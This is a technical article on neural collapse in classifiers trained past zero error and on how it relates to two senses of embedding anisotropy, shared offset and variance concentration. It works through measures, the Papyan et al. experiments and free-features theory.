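# Neural collapse and anisotropy: the geometry of embeddings from trained classifiers

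## Class embeddings, linear heads and the meanings of anisotropy

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in neural network classifiers when training continues well after they have stopped making mistakes on their training data. The network's vectors for members of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes move apart until they sit symmetrically around a common centre. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the effect in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, after finding it in image classifiers.

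A set of vectors is anisotropic when it is spread unevenly across directions. Researchers know anisotropy mainly as a trait of language models, and often treat it as a defect because the vectors for unrelated words or sentences point nearly the same way, which makes the angle between two vectors a poor guide to how alike two texts are. Vectors that represent inputs are called embeddings. Search and recommendation systems depend on them, and many come from networks that learned to classify. Whether long training as a classifier makes embeddings anisotropic depends on the setting and on which of two senses of "anisotropic" is meant, since a set of vectors can satisfy one without the other.

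### From an input to a class

A classifier of this kind has two parts. All the layers except the last form a feature map, which turns an input x (such as an image or a stretch of text) into a vector h of d numbers, called the feature or embedding of x. The last layer is a linear head, which computes the scores Wh + b, where W is a matrix with one row per class and b is a list of biases. The row w_k is the class vector of class k, and the score of that class is w_k · h + b_k. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

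Training needs a measure of how good the scores are. The softmax function first turns the scores z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

The cross-entropy loss is then −log p_y, where y is the correct class. With two classes, if the correct one leads by 1, its probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it leads by 5, the probability is 0.993 and the loss is 0.007. The network answers correctly in both cases, so the training error (the share of wrong answers) is zero, but the loss keeps falling as the lead grows and would reach zero only at an infinite lead. Papyan and colleagues call the part of training after the error reaches zero the terminal phase.

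The easiest way to widen a lead is to lengthen the class vectors and features. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking every weight at each training step, by one part in ten thousand in the setting that *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses for comparison. Direction then matters more, because class vectors that point well away from one another produce a given lead with less length.

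### Features and class vectors

"Output embedding" can mean a feature or a class vector. Someone who runs a text encoder and stores its outputs is storing features, one for each input. Stollenwerk and colleagues use the phrase for the rows of the head, which are the class vectors. A language model that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so their vocabulary of 50,304 tokens gives 50,304 class vectors, however many texts the model reads. Features and class vectors align under neural collapse, but without collapse a finding about one can't be assumed to apply to the other.

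The loss also constrains the two differently. Adding the same vector m to every class vector changes every score by the same amount, the dot product of m and h. This produces a common factor in the numerator and denominator of the softmax, which cancels, so cross-entropy does not depend on the mean of the class vectors. Stollenwerk and colleagues use this fact to subtract the mean after every training step, leaving the probabilities and the loss unchanged. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) studies a common extra loss term that does change with the shift, a penalty on the size of the softmax denominator.

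Moving all the features by m, however, changes the score of class k by the dot product of w_k and m, which differs from class to class. If the head has biases that training can adjust, they can cancel this change. So a large common component among a model's class vectors is weak evidence about its features, and vice versa.

### Cosines, centring and covariance

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Because the angle is measured at the origin, shifting a whole cloud of points can change every cosine, even though it leaves every distance between the points unchanged.

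Centring subtracts the global mean from every vector, which removes the dependence on the cloud's position. Papyan and colleagues compute this mean over all training examples, while *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) averages the class means. The two results generally differ unless the classes are the same size.

The covariance matrix describes how the embeddings vary around their global mean μ. It is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. Its eigenvectors are d perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the embeddings along one of them. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance. For a classifier, the matrix is exactly the sum of a between-class part, the scatter of the class means around the global mean, and a within-class part, the scatter of examples around their own class mean.

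*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) analyzes language-model embeddings using the identity that the average squared length of the vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus the total variance. Embeddings can be anisotropic because their mean is large compared with the variance, or because the variance is spread unevenly across directions.

### Shared offset

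A set of vectors has a shared offset when its mean is long relative to its spread. The usual measure is the average cosine between random pairs of uncentred vectors. If the vectors have similar lengths, this average is close to the squared length of their mean divided by their average squared length.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) use the term in this sense in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, defining anisotropy as closeness in angle and measuring it by average cosine. They also tested whether the average cosine correlates with the length of the mean vector across layers, and found no significant correlation in most convolutional image networks. The ratio above suggests why this can happen, since a longer mean does not raise the cosines if the spread grows with it.

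### Variance concentration

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, reject average cosine as a measure of isotropy. They define a distribution as isotropic when its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so that the variance is the same in every direction, regardless of the mean. Anisotropy in this sense is variance concentration, where most of the centred variance lies in a few of the d directions.

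The simplest measure is the top-direction share, the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them. The participation ratio uses the whole spectrum:

PR = (λ_1 + … + λ_d)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_d²).

If r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR equals r, so it works as an effective number of dimensions between 1 and d. Rudman and colleagues build IsoScore, which runs from 0 to 1, by rescaling the vector of eigenvalues to a standard length, measuring its distance from a vector of ones and converting that distance into a fraction of dimensions used. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reduces a later variant of the score to (PR − 1)/(d − 1), and the same algebra works for the original. IsoScore is therefore a rescaled participation ratio, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

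Bernas and colleagues work through a four-dimensional example with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.001. The top direction holds 90.1% of the variance, PR is about 1.2 and the score is 0.073. They also note a limitation, which is that the score depends only on the eigenvalues, so two clouds with the same spectrum get the same score even if entirely different directions carry the variance.

Small samples lower the estimated participation ratio (PR). An isotropic Gaussian in 64 dimensions has PR = 64, but *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) gives about 51 for the covariance of 256 points drawn from it. Comparing PR between networks therefore requires samples of the same size.

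### Two clouds in the plane

Two clouds of four points each show that the senses of anisotropy are distinct. The round cloud is (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1), a small square far from the origin. The thin cloud is (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), a long rectangle around the origin. The table gives the measures for both, and for the round cloud after centring. The average cosine is over the six pairs of distinct points.

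| Cloud | Average cosine | Top-direction share | Participation ratio | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, far from the origin | 0.993 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Round, after centring | −0.333 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Thin, centred on the origin | −0.333 | 99% | 1.02 | 0.02 |

The round cloud is about as anisotropic as a cloud can be by average cosine, but perfectly isotropic by the covariance measures. The thin cloud shows the opposite pattern. Centring removes the round cloud's high cosine without changing its other measurements. After centring, the average cosine is −0.333 for both the square and the rectangle. The value is this far from 0 only because there are so few points. For a large centred sample it is close to 0 whatever the shape, as *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) notes.

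Skipping the centring step also distorts the covariance measures. The participation ratio of the round cloud is 1.01 when computed from the raw coordinates, because the offset is counted as one very large direction of variance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres its embeddings before computing the ratio for this reason. *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* (2026), by contrast, defines its top-direction share on the raw matrix of item embeddings, so a high value there can come from either sense of anisotropy.

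Real embeddings often have both a large common mean and a few dominant directions. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that, in several sets of word vectors, the common mean's length was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' average length. After they subtracted the mean, roughly 8 of 300 directions held much of the remaining energy for most words.

Offset and concentration can also rank encoders differently in practice. Parupudi (2026) measured nineteen text encoders in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. E5-large is more anisotropic than Mistral-7B by offset, with an average cosine of 0.696 compared with 0.466. But Mistral-7B is much more anisotropic by concentration, with an IsoScore of 0.004 compared with 0.118 for E5-large.

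One dispute in the literature concerns this distinction. Godey and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Biś and colleagues that subtracting the mean from language-model representations leaves them almost perfectly isotropic. Rudman and colleagues object that the score behind this result is near 1 for any centred data, and that by their own measure no contextual model they tested scores above 0.18. The disputed score comes from Mu and Viswanath. For each unit direction c, it sums exp(c·v) over all vectors v, and then divides the smallest sum by the largest. Their expansion of the score contains the mean in one term and the spectrum in the next, so it mixes the two senses of anisotropy, offset and uneven variance. Rudman and colleagues overstate their objection a little, since Mu and Viswanath got only 0.6 for one set of vectors after removing both the mean and the top two directions. But they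 are right that a high score does not establish even variance. The earlier result still supports a claim about offset, that the common mean accounts for much of the high cosine similarity.

### Where neural collapse fits

Neural collapse has four parts, which Papyan and colleagues number NC1 to NC4. In NC1, features shrink onto their class means. In NC2, the centred class means converge to a simplex frame, K vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosines all equal −1/(K−1). In NC3, the class vectors align with the centred class means, up to a common scale. In NC4, the head comes to pick the class whose mean is nearest to the feature.

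NC2 needs the word "centred" because uncentred class means don't always form a simplex frame. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model with a squared-error loss, the uncentred means change from a simplex frame to a set of vectors at right angles as the penalty on the head's biases grows. Centring these vectors turns them into a simplex frame.

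In a simplex frame, all the pairwise cosines must equal −1/(K−1), not only their average. Centred vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, expands that square to show that K centred vectors of equal length have an average cosine of exactly −1/(K−1) in any arrangement. The flat rectangle above has the same average, −1/3, as a regular tetrahedron, which is the true simplex frame for four classes. An average near −1/(K−1) is therefore no evidence of a simplex, and the evidence has to come from how little the individual cosines vary. Abrahao withdraws earlier claims of his own that rested on the average.

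Most reports of anisotropy in language models, by contrast, use uncentred cosines. The same network can therefore have vectors that are crowded into a narrow cone, as these reports describe, and class means that are spread as widely as possible once centred, as neural collapse describes. For example, ten class means of unit length that form a simplex frame have pairwise cosines of −0.11, as NC2 requires. Adding the same vector of length 3, at right angles to all of them, to each mean raises these cosines to 0.89. Subtracting the overall mean returns them to −0.11.

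A simplex frame therefore doesn't determine the size of the shared offset. It does require the class means to vary equally along K − 1 directions, where K is the number of classes. Whether this counts as variance concentration depends on how K compares with the dimension d. Ten classes in 512 dimensions use nine directions and leave 503 empty, while 513 classes could fill the space evenly.

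## Balanced image classifiers trained past zero error

Those counts describe a perfect simplex frame. The first evidence that real networks approach one came from image classifiers that Papyan and colleagues trained on seven standard datasets. Five of these have ten classes (MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10), while CIFAR-100 has 100 and ImageNet has 1,000. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of training images, which required cutting MNIST to 5,000 images per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600.

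On each dataset they trained three convolutional designs, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, with a depth chosen to suit the difficulty of the data. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, with a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ (10⁻⁴ on ImageNet). Training lasted 350 epochs, or passes over the data (300 on ImageNet). They used neither dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, nor augmentation, which randomly crops or flips the images. Omitting either one makes it easier for a network to fit its training set exactly. Ordinary image training usually includes augmentation.

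They repeated each combination at 25 learning rates, or 10 for ImageNet, training 480 networks in total. From each combination they kept the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch, so the published curves come from 21 networks. Some of the datasets contain mislabelled images, which can keep the training error from reaching zero. The researchers therefore count the terminal phase as starting at the epoch when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet.

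### The measured quantities

Write μ_k for the mean feature of class k, μ for the global mean, and m_k = μ_k − μ for the centred class mean. The between-class and within-class parts of the covariance matrix are

Σ_B = average over classes of m_k m_kᵀ,

Σ_W = average over examples of (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ.

Papyan and colleagues measure NC1 with tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K, where tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) and † marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions it doesn't send to zero and maps the rest to zero. This noise-to-signal ratio compares the scatter within classes to the separation between them. The 2020 paper states NC1 more loosely, as Σ_W → 0. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, prefer the ratio because scatter matters only relative to the size of the class means. In their experiments, Σ_W never reached zero and kept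 full rank.

NC2 requires the vectors m_k to have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles. The standard deviation of ‖m_k‖ across classes, divided by the average, measures how much the lengths vary. Over all pairs of classes, the standard deviation of cos(m_j, m_k) measures how much the angles vary, and the average of |cos(m_j, m_k) + 1/(K−1)| measures how far the cosines are from −1/(K−1). Both angle measures use the cosine of each pair, not just the average cosine.

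For NC3, let M be the d × K matrix with the m_k as its columns. The measure is

‖ Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ ‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. For NC4 it is the share of test images on which the head and the nearest training class mean give different answers.

All of these quantities fell during training, and NC1 kept falling well after the terminal phase began. The researchers also measured the lengths and angles of the class vectors, without centring them, and the cosines again approached −1/(K−1). K vectors of equal length can have those cosines only if they sum to zero, so the class vectors of these networks had almost no shared offset. Weight decay is a likely reason, since it shrinks the mean of the class vectors and cross-entropy does not oppose this. These measurements don't show whether the features also lacked a shared offset, because the researchers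 centred the feature means before computing the cosines.

Many later papers compress NC2 into a single number, which Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, sets out in a review of the field. It starts from the Gram matrix G, which holds the dot products between class means, and compares it with the Gram matrix of a simplex frame:

NC2 = ‖ G/‖G‖ − (I − 11ᵀ/K)/√(K−1) ‖,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Kothapalli also computes NC4 on training examples, whereas the original curves use test images.

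### From NC1 and NC2 to NC3 and NC4

The four properties are not independent. Papyan and colleagues prove that if the features satisfy NC1 and NC2 exactly, a head fitted by least squares must satisfy NC3 and NC4. They start from a 1990 result of Webb and Lowe on heads trained with squared-error loss while the features stay fixed. This loss compares the K scores with a target that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For classes of equal size, with Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W, the best head is

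W = (1/K) Mᵀ Σ_T†,  b = (1/K) 1 − Wμ.

Σ_W is zero by NC1, so Σ_T = Σ_B = (1/K) M Mᵀ. Substituting this gives W = Mᵀ(M Mᵀ)†, the pseudoinverse of M.

By NC2, the columns of M form a simplex frame, so M has K − 1 nonzero singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions), all equal to a number s. Its pseudoinverse is therefore its transpose divided by s², which gives W = Mᵀ/s². Every class vector w_k is the centred mean m_k times the same constant, 1/s², which is NC3.

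The score of class k for a feature h is now m_k · (h − μ)/s² + 1/K, so the head picks the class with the largest m_k · (h − μ). The squared distance from h to that class's mean is

‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2 m_k · (h − μ) + ‖m_k‖².

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, by NC2. The class with the smallest distance therefore has the largest m_k · (h − μ), which is NC4.

The 480 networks were trained with cross-entropy, not squared error, so the paper gives a second proof for that loss. It uses a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which shows that a linear head trained by gradient descent on fixed, separable features approaches the classifier with the widest margin between classes. On collapsed features, this classifier also has NC3 and NC4. Both proofs assume collapsed features, so they explain why the head aligns with the features but not why the features form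 a simplex. The free-features model addresses that question.

Han and colleagues point out that using the bias given by the formula for b is equivalent to subtracting the global mean from every feature before classifying it. A least-squares head with a free bias therefore does not limit the offset shared by all features, which affects their anisotropy.

### Test accuracy after zero error

Papyan and colleagues measured how much each network's test accuracy changed between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch. The table gives this change in percentage points.

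| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Eighteen of the 21 networks improved, with a median gain of about 0.35 points and a mean of 0.50. The three that got worse were all trained on the datasets with the most classes. On ImageNet, ResNet fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet from 65.04% to 62.38%.

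This is weak evidence that collapse itself helps. The researchers had selected each network for its test error in the last epoch, which biases the comparison toward that epoch. They also had no control group that trained equally long without collapsing, so the gains could come from longer training or from the scheduled cuts in the learning rate. The networks also became more resistant to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. The smallest alteration that changes the prediction, relative to the size of the image, rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, a gap that suggests a few networks account for most of the improvement.

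### The anisotropy of a fully collapsed network

Suppose that K classes of equal size have collapsed completely, and subtract the global mean from every feature. Two features drawn at random come from the same class with probability 1/K, in which case their cosine is 1. Otherwise it is −1/(K−1). The average cosine is

1/K − ((K−1)/K) × 1/(K−1) = 0.

For ten classes this is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.111, which is exactly zero. By this measure the network is perfectly isotropic.

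The covariance matrix leads to a different answer because, with no variance within classes, its only nonzero eigenvalues are the K − 1 equal ones of the simplex frame. The participation ratio is therefore K − 1. The table lists this ratio for three of the combinations that Papyan and colleagues trained.

| Network and dataset | K | d | Average centred cosine | Top-direction share | Participation ratio | Share of dimensions |
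|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 512 | 0 | 11.1% | 9 | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2,048 | 0 | 1.0% | 99 | 4.8% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,048 | 0 | 0.1% | 999 | 48.8% |

The collapsed CIFAR-10 network is isotropic by average cosine but extremely anisotropic by participation ratio. The ImageNet network has the same type of collapse but fills about half of its space. The top-direction share distinguishes these cases poorly because it is low in all three. A simplex frame has no dominant direction, and its concentration comes from the number of empty directions.

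The zero in the cosine column is expected in a large centred sample, so the spread of the cosines is more informative. For centred vectors of equal length, the average squared cosine over random pairs is 1 divided by the participation ratio. In the ten-class network, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore about 0.33, compared with 0.044 for vectors spread evenly over 512 dimensions. All of the spread in the network's cosines comes from class membership, because two images have a cosine of 1 if they share a class and −0.11 otherwise.

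Without centring, the average cosine also depends on the offset, which collapse does not determine. In many networks, the features come out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so no two features can have a negative cosine. After complete collapse with equally long features, the average over random pairs is then at least 1/K, because same-class pairs alone contribute that much. It equals 1/K when the class means are at right angles, as in an orthogonal frame, which centring turns into a simplex frame. This minimum is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for a thousand, far below the averages for the text encoders in the previous section.

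In some networks, the class means seem to move towards right angles. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on four image datasets. Late in training, between 24% and 56% of the units in the last hidden layer were inactive on every example of a given class, and most of these were active for some other class. A unit that is zero for one class adds nothing to the dot product of that class's mean with any other, so this pattern pushes class means towards right angles. This evidence is indirect because it comes from counts of inactive units, not measurements of angles.

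### How close ordinary training gets

The same experiments show how close a network can get to the limit in 300 epochs. The networks had six hidden layers of 4,096 units and were trained with a squared-error loss. The figures are averages over ten random seeds, and the arrows in the table go from the value for the untrained network to the value at the end of training. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto report NC1 and NC2, and the fourth column converts their NC2 value q into a participation ratio for the class means, (K−1)(1 − q²/2)². This formula holds when the Gram matrix is computed from the centred means without normalising their lengths.

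| Dataset | NC1 | NC2 | Participation ratio of class means | Limit (K − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.70 → 0.27 | 5.1 → 8.4 | 9 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.84 → 0.19 | 3.8 → 8.7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 1.01 → 0.19 | 2.2 → 8.7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 1.27 → 0.19 | 3.7 → 95 | 99 |

The class means had reached 93% to 96% of the largest possible participation ratio by the time NC2 stopped near 0.2, so that value is a smaller departure from a simplex than it sounds. Training made the class means more evenly spread. If the embeddings of a collapsed classifier lie in few directions, this is because variance within classes has disappeared, not because the classes have crowded together.

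Han and colleagues trained the three convolutional designs with squared error on five datasets and split the loss into parts. The part that depends on the arrangement of the class means shrank fastest. They conclude that networks spread out the class means early and keep compressing each class afterward.

How much compression does it take before the embeddings are concentrated? Let t be the total within-class variance divided by the total between-class variance, tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B. The total variance is then (1 + t) tr Σ_B. The sum of squared eigenvalues of the full covariance matrix is at least that of Σ_B alone, which is at least (tr Σ_B)²/(K − 1). It follows that

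participation ratio ≤ (K − 1)(1 + t)².

With ten classes, the upper bound is 36 when t = 1, about 10.9 when t = 0.1, and 9.2 when t = 0.01. Most of the concentration therefore occurs long before collapse is complete.

This affects how to interpret runs that fail to collapse. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, uses t as the measure of NC1 and requires it to fall below 0.01 for most ReLU networks. In one run, Rupa trained a fully connected network with layers of 512 units on MNIST for 600 epochs, using cross-entropy and Adam, a popular alternative to SGD. The network fitted at least 99% of the training images by epoch 20, but t kept oscillating between about 0.08 and 0.13 and never fell below 0.076. By Rupa's criterion, the network did not collapse. But by the bound above, its participation ratio was at most about 11.5 out of 512, close to the limit of 9 for complete collapse. Networks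 that Rupa switched to squared error after 200 epochs met the criterion, typically around epoch 300.

Rupa's values and those of Papyan and colleagues are not comparable, even though both are called NC1. The original measure leaves out within-class scatter at right angles to the class means, because the pseudoinverse discards those directions. A network could therefore score zero on it and still have a high participation ratio. The ratio t includes scatter in every direction, so only t supports the bound.

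Some networks stay further from collapse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained networks on four benchmarks, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a text encoder, for comments and sentence pairs. NC1 dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Only one of the four datasets, the sentence pairs, has classes of equal size. The ResNet-50 vectors are also unusual because they have 100,352 entries (2,048 × 7 × 7), the size of the network's last feature map before it averages over image positions. The linear head reads only the 2,048 averages, which can vary less within a class than the full map does. The result is therefore good evidence that standard fine-tuning does not collapse the full map, but weaker evidence about the embedding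 people normally store.

Architecture may also affect how concentrated the variance is. *Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels* (2026) reports that the 30 directions with the most variance hold 97% to 99% of it in ResNet features, but only 69% to 80% in the features of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The study attributes the gap to architecture, but transformers that had collapsed less would show the same gap. Vision transformers can also have concentrated features. In a small one that Rupa trained on MNIST, t levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021, which caps the participation ratio at 9.4 out of 128.

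Networks with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, come closer to collapse as they get deeper. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) trained such networks with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs on two image datasets and one of film reviews. The measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 all improved as the number of blocks grew. This matches their theorem that, under certain conditions on weight decay, the best possible solutions approach exact collapse as depth increases. However, few practical runs last 5,000 epochs, and the researchers report only the transformer runs that converged.

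Extra layers can also move a network away from the simplex. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) replaces the linear head of a ResNet-20 with a stack of fully connected ReLU layers. It reports that deeper stacks gave average class scores of lower effective rank on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while wider stacks generally gave a higher rank. Class scores of lower rank no longer have the K − 1 equal directions of a simplex, so they can concentrate in fewer directions than neural collapse predicts. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that residual networks avoid this because they can form the simplex once and then pass it through the remaining blocks unchanged, without increasing the weight decay penalty.

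A few researchers reject neural collapse entirely. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that inspection of feature layers, in deep networks and in the visual cortex, does not support it. The paper objects to the idea that each class becomes a single point, which would make the shape of the variation within a class irrelevant. Taken literally, that idea is false for trained networks, as the full-rank Σ_W of Han and colleagues shows. For many networks, though not all, the measurements on training data above support the weaker claim that within-class scatter becomes small relative to the distance between classes.

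### Earlier layers

Layers before the last also collapse, but to a lesser degree. This matters because people who want general-purpose embeddings sometimes take them from those layers. In the six-layer networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, NC1 decreased from each layer to the next once training had begun, and decreased in every layer as training went on. They cite a 2023 study by Parker and colleagues that also found weaker collapse in intermediate layers.

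Súkeník and colleagues show theoretically that any fixed number of final layers, such as the last five, approaches NC1 and NC2 as a residual network gets deeper. Whether collapse also reaches a fixed fraction of the layers, such as the last tenth, remains open, though they expect it to set in gradually across those layers.

In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST and measured how many directions the inputs to the second and third layers span. Even after the networks had fitted the training images almost perfectly, these inputs spanned at least 93% of the available directions. They would have spanned less than 10% if the ten classes had collapsed to ten points in these layers. The count includes any direction with a strength above a billionth of the strongest, so it rules out exact collapse but doesn't show how evenly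 the variance is spread. An earlier layer can still have a low participation ratio when its features span nearly the whole space.

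## The model with free features: why the simplex is optimal

Papyan and colleagues assume collapsed features in their proofs. To explain why features collapse, theorists use the free-features model, a simplified training problem that Mixon, Parshall and Pi introduced in 2020. Most papers call it the unconstrained features model. It drops every layer before the head and lets the optimizer set the d numbers in each training example's feature to any values. Theorists justify this on the grounds that a large network has enough parameters to map its training inputs to almost any features.

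Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, study a version close to ordinary training. There are K classes with n examples each, so N = Kn examples in total. The problem is to minimize

(1/N) Σ ℓ(W h_i + b, y_i) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

over the head's weights W, its biases b and the d × N matrix H, whose columns are the features. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, and the three λs set the strength of the penalties, which stand in for weight decay. Real training has no penalty on the features themselves. Zhu and colleagues argue that weight decay in the earlier layers has a similar effect, because small weights cannot turn bounded inputs into long features.

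### Why the features of a class coincide

Massion and colleagues give a short proof of this part. Hold W and b fixed and take one class, whose n features have the average h̄. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function at the average of some points is at most the average of its values at those points. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in the scores, and the scores are linear in the feature, so moving every feature of the class to h̄ cannot raise the average loss. The move does lower the feature penalty whenever the features differ, because

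(1/n) Σ ‖h_i‖² = ‖h̄‖² + (1/n) Σ ‖h_i − h̄‖².

The last term is the scatter within the class. Removing it always gives a better arrangement, so every minimum satisfies NC1 exactly. The argument doesn't depend on class sizes or on how the labels encode the classes.

Collapse in this model requires the penalty on the features. The loss depends on a feature only through its scores, so scatter at right angles to every class vector does not change the loss. With ten classes in 512 dimensions, there are at least 502 such directions. As Tirer and Bruna (2022) note in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, squared error without any penalties has infinitely many minima, and gradient descent from a random start typically ends at one that has not collapsed. In the model, then, the very low participation ratio of a collapsed ten-class network comes from weight decay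 as much as from the loss.

### Why the class means form a simplex

Once each class is a single point, the unknowns are the K class means, which form the columns of a d × K matrix H̄. Let Z = W H̄ be the K × K matrix whose column k holds the scores of class k before the bias. Many pairs W and H̄ have the same product Z. The pair with the smallest penalty has a total penalty of

√(n λ_W λ_H) × (the sum of the singular values of Z).

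Zhu and colleagues use this identity to replace the original problem, which is not convex, with a convex one in Z and b.

The rest follows from symmetry. If the classes are the same size, renumbering them changes nothing in the objective. Take any best solution, renumber its classes in every possible way and average the results. By convexity the average is at least as good, and it has one value on the diagonal of Z and another everywhere else. Some best Z therefore has the form

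Z = α (I − 11ᵀ/K) + γ 11ᵀ/K.

Here α is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds each of the others, and the γ term adds γ/K to every score. The singular values of Z are α, which occurs K − 1 times, and |γ|. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the cross-entropy, so a nonzero γ only raises the penalty, and the best choice is γ = 0.

The last step is to get from the scores back to the features. Among the pairs (W, H̄) that produce this Z, the one with the smallest penalty has W equal to a multiple of H̄ᵀ, which is NC3. H̄ᵀH̄ is therefore a multiple of I − 11ᵀ/K, the matrix of dot products of a simplex frame. So the class means form a simplex frame before any centring, and because the vectors in such a frame sum to zero, the features have no shared offset.

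Zhu and colleagues prove the stronger statement that every global minimum has this form if d is at least K. The symmetry step fails when classes differ in size, and a simplex frame does not fit in d dimensions when K exceeds d + 1. Later sections cover both cases.

The penalties also determine how far apart the classes end up. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives a best lead of α = log(1 + K(1 − c)/c), where c = K√(n λ_W λ_H). For K = 10 and c = 0.2, the lead is 3.7 and the correct class gets a probability of 0.82. If c reaches 1, the penalties outweigh any gain and all the features shrink to zero. A value of 0.2 is plausible, since Zhu and colleagues set λ_W to 0.01 and λ_H to 0.00001 in one experiment, which by this formula gives c = 0.22 for the 5,000 images per class of CIFAR-10.

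The last step of the derivation matters most for anisotropy. Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, stresses that two sets of features can give identical scores while having different angles. Multiplying the features by any invertible matrix A and the head by its inverse changes neither the scores nor the loss, but A can stretch the features arbitrarily far along one direction. The loss determines the scores, but the features form a simplex frame only because of the penalties on W and H together, so a claim that cross-entropy "produces" evenly spread classes is incomplete without these penalties.

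The solution uses K − 1 directions however large d is. To test whether the other directions matter, Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on MNIST and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with only ten feature dimensions. Accuracy was about the same as with the usual width. When fully collapsed, such a network has a participation ratio of 9 out of 10, compared with 9 out of 512 for the usual ResNet-18. How concentrated the variance looks therefore depends on the chosen width as well as on the collapse.

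### Every local minimum is global

The problem is convex in Z but not in W and H, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck in a bad local minimum. Zhu and colleagues prove that when d is larger than K, every local minimum is global, and every other point where the gradient vanishes is a strict saddle, meaning that the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Their proof finds such a direction among those at right angles to all the class vectors, which exist because d exceeds K. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes strict saddles. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves the same property for squared error.

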